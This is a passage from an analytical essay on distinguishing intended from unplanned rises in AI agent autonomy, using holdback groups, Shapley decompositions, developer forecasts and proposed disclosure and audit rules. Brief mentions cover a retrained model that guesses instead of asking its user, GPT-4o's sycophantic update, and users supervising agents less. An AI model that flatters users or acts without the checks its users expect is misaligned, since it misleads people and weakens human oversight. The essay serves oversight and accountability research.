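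A missing forecast is informative only if the company usually writes forecasts. Suppose a company makes 200 launches in a year. If 190 of the launch reviews include a forecast of the effect on actions per prompt, and those forecasts add up to a rise of one, then a measured rise of six is strong evidence that nobody expected most of the increase. If only ten reviews include a forecast, the teams behind the other 190 launches may have expected a rise without writing it down.

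Explanations given after the event are much weaker evidence because whoever gives them already knows the result. In its February 2026 study, Anthropic gave reasons why turns might get shorter and reasons why they might get longer, which together could explain a rise, a fall or a flat line equally well. Anthropic acknowledged that it couldn't measure these changes separately, and that factors it hadn't identified had probably contributed to the decline after mid-January. Explaining results afterwards is reasonable in an exploratory study, but it doesn't show what Anthropic had expected the previous autumn.

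Records are also hard to reconstruct later. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, says that by the time a company learns of a serious incident, the relevant information may be scattered, lost or overwritten. Records of a slow rise in autonomy could be even harder to reconstruct, since a company might notice the rise only after a year, when the people who made the early decisions have moved to other teams.

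### What each cause predicts

The table below uses two comparison groups, each with a fixed set of accounts. The pinned group keeps an old model but receives every product change. The holdback group keeps the old product but receives new models.

| Cause of the rise | Timing | Who is affected | Pinned group | Holdback group | What the records should contain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New classifier or categories | Jump on the date of the switch | Everyone whose data the new method scores | Rises | Rises | A dated change of method |
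| Different mix of users | Follows sign-ups and departures | The overall average, not similar users | No change | No change | Sign-up figures, marketing plans |
| Launch or new default | Jump or steeper slope at launch | Users who receive the change | Rises | No change | A forecast of more unattended work |
| More capable model | After each user adopts the model | Users of the new model | No change | Rises | A target for longer independent work |
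| Users supervising less | Gradual, as each user gains experience | Longer-standing users | Rises | Rises | No forecast that users would check less |
| Outside tools | As the tool spreads | Accounts that run the tool | Rises | Rises | No forecast by the model's maker, but perhaps a plan by the toolmaker |
| Side effect of training | After each user adopts the model | Users of the new model | No change | Rises | Other aims, and no forecast of a rise |
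| Accumulated experiments | Many small steps | Users who receive the changes | Rises | No change | Many approvals for other reasons, and no forecast of the total |

Greater capability and a side effect of training look the same in usage data because both arrive with a new model. Replays can show whether the model works longer because it makes fewer mistakes or because it guesses when it should ask. But the company might have wanted it to guess, so the records are still needed. A new default and a year of experiments differ in the data only in timing, and even that difference disappears if the company introduces the default gradually.

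Several causes usually act together, so an analyst will rarely find one of these patterns by itself. The next step is to estimate how much each cause contributed.

### Dividing up a rise of six actions

Suppose the average on an invented coding product rises from 10 to 16 actions per prompt in a year.

| Cause | Actions added | Comparison that gives the number |
|---|---|---|
| New default | 2 | In December, a random 1% of accounts on the old default average 14 actions, while the rest average 16 |
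| User mix | 1 | A Kitagawa decomposition: software firms' share of prompts grew by 10 percentage points, and they average 10 more actions than other customers |
| New model | 1.5 | The same old requests take 1.5 more actions with the new model than with the old one |
| Outside scripts | 1 | The average rises by 6 with scripted prompts included and by 5 without them |
| Unexplained | 0.5 | The total rise of 6, minus the 5.5 above |

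The records then show which of these rises the company intended. Suppose the company forecast two more actions per prompt in its launch review for the default, so it intended that part. In its training plan for the new model, it aimed for more finished tasks and forecast no change in actions, so the 1.5 actions the model added are a candidate for drift. It made no forecast about scripts, so the one action they added is also a candidate from its point of view, even though the people who wrote the scripts chose it. The change in user mix raised the average without making anyone's agent work more independently, so it doesn't count as drift.

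The candidates for unplanned drift add up to 2.5 actions, if the rise lasts. The company knows what caused all 2.5, so being able to explain a rise doesn't show that anyone planned it.

### When the shares depend on the order

The contributions above add up easily because the example assumes that each cause has the same effect whatever else has changed. Real causes can strengthen or weaken each other. Here are the actions per prompt on another invented product:

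| | Old model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| Old default | 10 | 12 |
| New default | 11 | 16 |

Together, the two changes add six actions. The new default adds one action with the old model but four with the new one. Perhaps removing approval prompts made little difference with the old model because it often stopped to ask questions anyway, whereas the new model keeps working unless someone stops it.

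Two teams could therefore report different effects for the same default and both be right. A team that tested it in March, before the new model came out, would find an effect of one, while a team that used a holdback group in December would find an effect of four.

The Shapley average is a way of dividing up the total without favouring either order. It comes from game theory, where it divides a joint gain among the players who produced it. Audoly, McGee and colleagues (2025), in *A Practitioner's Note on the Shapley-Owen-Shorrocks Decomposition*, explain how economists use it to divide an outcome among its causes. The analyst considers every order in which the changes could have happened, notes how much each change adds when its turn comes, and takes the average:

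- **Default:** 1 if it comes first, 4 if it comes second, for an average of 2.5.
- **Model:** 2 if it comes first, 5 if it comes second, for an average of 3.5.

These add up to six. The default alone adds one action and the model alone adds two, so the other three appear only when both are present. The Shapley average splits those three evenly between the default and the model.

For any number of changes n, the contribution of change j is:

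Cⱼ = sum over every set S of the other changes of [ s! (n − s − 1)! / n! ] × [ f(S and j) − f(S) ]

Here s is the number of changes in S, and f(S) is the indicator's value if only those changes have happened. The fraction with the factorials is the proportion of all orders in which exactly the changes in S come before j. With two changes, there are two orders, so each fraction is one half.

Audoly and colleagues list four properties, and only this method has all of them. The contributions add up to the total, the order of the changes doesn't matter, and a change that never has an effect gets a contribution of zero. The method is also linear, so doubling the outcome doubles every contribution.

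These are sensible rules for dividing a total, but they don't make 2.5 the true effect of the default. If the company restored the old default today, the average would fall by four actions. The result is also unique only if each change is either present or absent. Other causes, such as users' experience, vary by degree. For these, *Axiomatic Attribution for Multilinear Functions* (2011) proves that a certain set of conditions selects a single method for one class of functions, but not for functions outside it.

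The calculation also needs a value for every combination of changes. Two changes have four combinations, which a company could measure by randomly assigning accounts to each. Ten changes have 1,024, so the company would have to group the changes or rely on a statistical model.

Suppose one team changed the default and predicted one extra action, while another changed the model and predicted two. Each forecast was correct for its own change, but together the changes added six actions instead of three. The other three could be drift, although both changes were deliberate and the company knows exactly what caused the rise. A report that gave only the Shapley averages of 2.5 and 3.5 would hide this interaction and make both forecasts look wrong. To find such drift, the company has to compare the combined forecast with the combined effect.

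### What the unexplained remainder contains

The 0.5 in the first example that no known decision explains may be measurement error rather than drift. If each of the four estimates has a standard error of 0.3 and their errors are independent, the standard error of their sum is 0.6. The true remainder could then plausibly lie between about −0.7 and 1.7.

The remainder also includes changes that nobody logged. If an engineer deliberately raised the limit on an agent's steps but forgot to record it, the planned rise would look like drift. Comparisons can also miss part of an effect. Replaying old requests leaves out the harder jobs that people give a better model, so any actions those jobs add would end up in the remainder unless another comparison captured them.

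Interactions between changes can make the remainder much larger. In the second example, a company that tested each change alone would find effects of one and two, and half of the total rise would appear unexplained.

A small remainder doesn't rule out drift either. Users who check less might add two actions per prompt while an unlogged bug fix removes 1.5, leaving a remainder of only 0.5. Drift is change the developer didn't expect, so it can differ from the remainder, which is change the analyst hasn't explained. A large remainder is still a good reason to investigate, especially if it keeps growing or is concentrated in one group of users.

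### Positive evidence for each kind of drift

Evidence of drift through user habits would come from following the same people over time as they did similar tasks on a fixed model and product. It would show them letting the agent do more without approval, or catching fewer planted errors, when the developer had not forecast this. In February, Anthropic published a relevant forecast that the rate at which users interrupt Claude would eventually level off as they settled into a stable way of supervising. If the same users instead began interrupting less every month, without checking more in other ways, autonomy would have risen in a way that Anthropic had not publicly forecast, though it might have done so internally.

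If outside tools caused the rise, it would disappear from the data when accounts that run those tools were excluded. The developer's capacity plans would be especially useful evidence, since a company has to estimate how much computing power its customers will need. A company that bought enough for agents to run around the clock could hardly argue that it hadn't expected them to. Plans that forecast far less use than occurred would support the claim that the rise was drift from the developer's point of view.

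If the drift is a side effect of training, a replay with identical instructions could show that a new version asks fewer questions that only the user can answer. The developer could then retrain the model without the suspected reward. If the questions returned, the reward was very likely the cause. Retraining a large model is expensive, so a developer would probably use a smaller one, which might respond differently. The records would also need to show that the developer had other aims for the reward and hadn't forecast fewer questions. Finally, the effect would have to last, unlike GPT-4o's sycophancy.

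If drift built up over many experiments, a holdback group kept on the old version for a year would reveal the total effect, and the experiment plans would show that nobody forecast it. Rejected experiments could help explain how it happened. Suppose a company tests 100 changes and accepts 20. If the accepted changes raised actions per prompt by 2% on average and the rejected ones had no average effect, the company's rule for accepting changes probably favoured autonomy. If both groups raised actions per prompt by 2%, the cause is more likely to be the kind of changes engineers propose.

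### Whether shipping a product means choosing the rise

A critic could object that a company chooses every rise in autonomy in a product it ships, because it wrote the software, set the defaults and could withdraw the product. Feng and colleagues argue that developers can treat autonomy as a deliberate design decision, so a company that leaves it uncontrolled has arguably made a decision too.

However, a company can choose an action without choosing all of its effects. OpenAI chose to release the GPT-4o update but didn't want a more sycophantic model. The objection is more convincing as a claim about responsibility. A company can be responsible for a rise it didn't expect, particularly if it could easily have measured it. Once the company knows about a trend and leaves it alone, further growth may no longer be drift, but the earlier growth still is.

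A company can also relabel drift as strategy. If unattended sessions triple unexpectedly and revenue grows with them, the next annual plan might describe long-running agents as the company's direction. That plan may accurately record what the company wants from then on, but it isn't evidence that anyone wanted the increase before it happened.

Dated records make relabelling harder, especially if someone outside the company holds a copy. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) similarly argues for disclosure about models that AI companies use internally, because it creates a record that others can use to check later claims.

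Forecasts, like stated aims, are much easier to check if they contain numbers. Numbers also make it harder for a company to claim falsely, after an accident, that nobody saw the rise coming. But employees who expect lawyers to read their forecasts may write fewer of them, and it isn't clear how to prevent that.

### Rules and proposals for keeping records

The EU's code of practice comes closest to requiring records of both intended and observed autonomy. It is voluntary, but developers of the most advanced models can use it to comply with the EU's AI Act. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the Act's rules for general-purpose models took effect in August 2025, and the Commission was to start enforcing them a year later.

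A developer that signs the European Commission's code reports a model's past and expected uses and how the developer intends it to operate, and monitors the model after release. If a deliberate change to the model would seriously undermine the case that its risks are acceptable, the developer must update the report before releasing the change. Each update includes a dated changelog that explains what changed in the report and why. The code also lists a model's degree of autonomy as a possible source of risk.

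These reports could reveal a gap between expected and actual use. But the code is about large-scale risks and doesn't require a numerical forecast of autonomy, so a rise from 10 to 16 actions per prompt might never require an update. The full reports go to the EU's AI Office, and the public sees at most a summary.

Chan (2026), in *Requirements for Model Specifications in the EU GPAI Code of Practice*, argues that the code requires developers to describe any intended limits on autonomy that significantly affect the risk of losing control of a model. He also argues that developers can't simply say they have no intentions, because the code calls for a description of how they intend the model to operate. If a description seems incomplete, he suggests looking for indirect evidence, such as advertisements about a model's ability to work autonomously. His interpretation is plausible, but a stated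 limit doesn't show how much autonomy the developer expected. An agent's average number of actions could double without exceeding any limit.

Other proposals concern the models that AI companies use for their own research. California's law SB 53 requires developers to submit quarterly summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. Charnock and colleagues point out that neither this law nor the EU code specifies what developers should disclose about internal use. They suggest reporting how long models usually run without human steering (seconds, minutes, hours or days) and what proportion of changes to the training process a human expert reviews.

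*Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026), a report from the safety organisation Apollo Research, proposes a common reporting standard because each company currently chooses its own metrics and publishes them sporadically. If companies reported both the autonomy they observed and the level they had expected for each quarter, readers could look for drift. Much of the rise in autonomy inside these companies is clearly not drift, though. Pistillo and colleagues report that leading developers expect AI agents to run AI research without any human involvement by 2027 or 2028.

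Some engineering proposals set an intended level of autonomy for each agent. *Separating Capability from Permission* (2026) defines an "Allowed Autonomy Level", which is what an organisation authorises an agent to do regardless of what it can do. *Soei* (2026) proposes five levels for coding agents. An agent reaches a higher level for a type of task when recorded evidence meets a set standard, and loses it automatically if its results in real use become bad enough. Together, the two proposals would record the intended level and provide some evidence of whether it remains appropriate.

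Feng and colleagues propose autonomy certificates. To get one, a developer would submit an "autonomy case", evidence that its agent stays at or below a given level of autonomy. An evaluator could test this by gradually increasing the user's help until the agent succeeds often enough. The test measures how much help an agent needs, not how closely users supervise it in practice.

Data protection law may already require something similar for some agents. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) argues that the organisation responsible for the data must review an AI system's decisions and also use technical limits to stop the system from making decisions outside the range the organisation expects. To set such limits, the organisation has to decide what it expects, and a dated record of that decision would be useful.

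### What outsiders can establish

Outsiders can often show that an indicator has risen and roughly when, for example by using public code repositories. Anthropic reported in June 2026 that the share of GitHub projects with coding-agent activity had more than doubled since late 2025. This is good evidence that more projects use agents, but it doesn't show how closely people supervise them. Jellyfish Research studied turn duration without Anthropic's internal records by combining its customers' Claude Code logs with GitHub data.

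Outsiders can also test some causes. Researchers can give successive models the same tasks through the API, as long as the older versions remain available, and count how many actions each model takes and how many questions it asks. A large employer could randomly assign half of its teams to keep manual approval for three months. The result would apply only to that employer, but it would be much better evidence of a default's effect than comparing people who chose different settings.

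Intentions are harder to establish from outside a company, and a claim of drift is easier to refute than to prove. A single dated forecast can refute it, such as Anthropic's announcement that auto mode would let Claude work for longer. The lack of a public forecast is only weak evidence of drift, because companies keep most of their forecasts private.

Outside auditors could check private forecasts without publishing them. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX have agreed to hire external safety auditors by 31 December. The companies also set dates in January for control standards and board reviews. If those standards required a forecast of autonomy before each major launch, an auditor could confirm when the company wrote it and compare it with what happened.
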